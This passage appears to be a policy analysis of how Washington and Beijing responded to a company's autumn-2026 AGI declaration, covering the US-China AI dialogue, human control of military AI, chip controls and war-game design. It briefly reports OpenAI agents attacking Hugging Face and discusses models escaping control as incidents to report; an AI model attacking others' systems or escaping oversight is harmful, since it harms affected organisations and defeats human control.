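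Chinese accounts of the same agreement used ordinary language. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described "a dialogue on artificial intelligence" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In China Review News Agency's *中方：願同美方開展人工智能等領域對話溝通*, Guo called it an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. When a reporter asked whether China was moving towards the American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings between particular countries, he said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

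Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, but the Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so the difference in names means less than it seems to. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains this to its Indian readers. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, from the US government's international broadcaster VOA, refers to "SI (commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI)".

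In November, Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen, China, that the United States was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". Nobody seems to have thought he meant superintelligence as researchers use the word, presumably because his listeners knew he was talking about AI products that already existed. In the researchers' sense, this would have been a bigger claim than Brockman's, made by a head of state on his rival's territory, and the kind of official endorsement that frightens other governments.

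The president has been saying for months that America has superintelligence, which weakens the word as a signal. If an American laboratory did build it, he could hardly announce it by repeating that claim, and would need to describe what the system could do. That might be safer, since a description is harder to misread than a label, but an analyst who read one of his sentences out of context could still be badly misled.

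On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The auditor could perhaps check a company's claim to have built AGI, but auditing a company's controls mostly means checking that it follows its own procedures.

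Congress has been more specific about AGI. The defence authorisation act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, whose duties include studying technologies that could lead to AGI and assessing adversaries' progress towards it. The committee has good reason to examine foreign companies' declarations of AGI, but if it does its job, it should already have assessed their laboratories' progress before any such declaration.

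### What the two governments agreed to discuss

Washington and Beijing held their first official AI talks under this arrangement within their trade negotiations, giving the subject to officials who were already speaking to each other. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the AI talks in New York in September, during the eighth round of negotiations on tariffs and investment.

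Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, describes what Chinese participants wanted to cover next. China and the United States would first have to agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of behaviour show that a model is seriously out of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen to a side that failed to report. Yuyuan Tantian also wanted other countries to have a voice.

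A company's declaration of AGI doesn't obviously fit anywhere on that list. The incidents listed are models escaping or getting out of control, which are events someone can investigate. If a focal point for cooperation was forming in the autumn of 2026, it was dangerous incidents rather than declarations. A government could still use the channel to ask about a declaration, and that would probably be sensible.

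The follow-up was slow. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reports that on 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the China-US AI dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the department in charge.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. He still expected the rivalry to continue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next session and were still working out the agenda and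 participants.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In Xinhua's vaguer account, quoted by Rediff, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

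VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned the military agreement. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts. The 2026 understanding covers far more, but for now its terms are known only from Bessent's description. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

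The US kept restricting chips throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes an investigation into possible chip smuggling that was then causing trouble for the administration. The new rules are therefore very weak evidence of how anyone had reacted to a claim of AGI.

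### Whether China's leaders are aiming for AGI

A declaration can only alarm leaders who think AGI matters, and the evidence about China's leaders is mixed. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, said China should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the standard Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of tasks. A month later, the city of Beijing published measures to promote the same thing. An outsider can read these documents as a decision to race for AGI or as support for the domestic chatbot industry.

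China's national policy since then has focused on using AI. The State Council's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government with those targets can think it is winning even if it falls behind in building the most capable model.

Chinese diplomats talk in similar terms. Global Times' *AI is not the exclusive domain of major powers* (2026) reports Mao Ning's statement in June that AI shouldn't become a tool for competition and confrontation. Lianhe Zaobao's *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026) quotes Guo as saying in October that every country should be able to develop AI independently and use it to solve real problems. But these statements are aimed largely at the developing countries that Beijing wants on its side, and a spokesperson would be unlikely to use them to announce a race for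 military advantage.

A government's purchases may be better evidence of what it believes about AGI than its speeches are. Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that China could buy under an American licence in November, and Bessent said that Chinese orders for it were scarce because the country was trying to build its own chips. If China's leaders had believed in September that an American company had AGI and that they had only months to catch up, they would presumably have bought every H200 they could get.

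That inference has some weaknesses. Bessent had a political interest in making the controls look effective and China look far behind. Chinese companies could also get computing power in other ways, such as by renting it abroad. A government that expects Washington to cut off its chip supply may think it urgent to make its own, even if that slows it down for a year or two.

China's security services seem more worried about AI than its diplomats sound. The Los Angeles Times mentions an article in which the head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. The concern is what AI could do to China, whoever builds it, and a minister could share it without believing in a race to AGI.

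### War games

Researchers could in principle use a war game to study how officials would respond if a company announced AGI, but no published game appears to isolate the effect of the announcement.

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, comes fairly close to testing how governments would respond to a declaration of AGI. Teams act as governments and AI companies and choose which technologies to develop as AI becomes more powerful. Its facilitators reviewed 43 games they had run over about four years and reported that racing made the simulated world less stable and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. These are the facilitators' impressions, however, and the players were reacting to each other's growing capabilities as well as to anything a company said about them. Players in the exercises behind *AI 2027* also had much more to respond to than a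 declaration.

A better-designed game would give every team the same intelligence about a rival's AI system, then tell half of them that the company that built it had publicly declared AGI. Any difference between the groups too large to be chance would come from the declaration. This would take many teams, because if eight of twenty escalated after hearing the declaration and five of twenty did so without it, the gap could easily be chance. The players would also need to resemble the officials who would make the real decision, and Chinese officials are unlikely to take part in an American think tank's game.

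### What the public record can't show

Governments don't publish most of what they think about a rival's technology, so the lack of a public reply doesn't rule out a private response. After 3 September, a Chinese intelligence agency could have written an urgent assessment of Astra, or a general could have asked for money to counter it, without the press finding out.

September is also hard to interpret because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a report on the launch in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, notes that the models responsible were unrelated to Astra and that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the attack. Officials and commentators repeatedly raised risks of this kind that autumn. Amodei warned about swarms of agents and Yuyuan Tantian about models that escape, and the two governments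 set up a channel for incidents.

The July attack could make governments seem more or less responsive to AGI claims than they are. If Beijing quietly changed its plans in September, it may have been reacting to the attack rather than to Brockman. But the attack may also have so occupied officials that they ignored a claim they would have answered in a quieter year.

Domestic politicians may react to company leaders sooner than rival states do. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and one of the people who proposed MAIM, published the essay "Superintelligence is Arriving". It warned about a loss of human control but did not claim that Meta had built superintelligence. According to VOA, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. One member of Congress can't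 stop a laboratory, but a rival that wants American AI development slowed might well prefer to wait and see whether Congress slows it.

Some government responses take much longer than a few weeks. China released its national AI plan sixteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. If the Astra launch prompted a Chinese programme on the same timetable, Beijing would announce it in January 2028.
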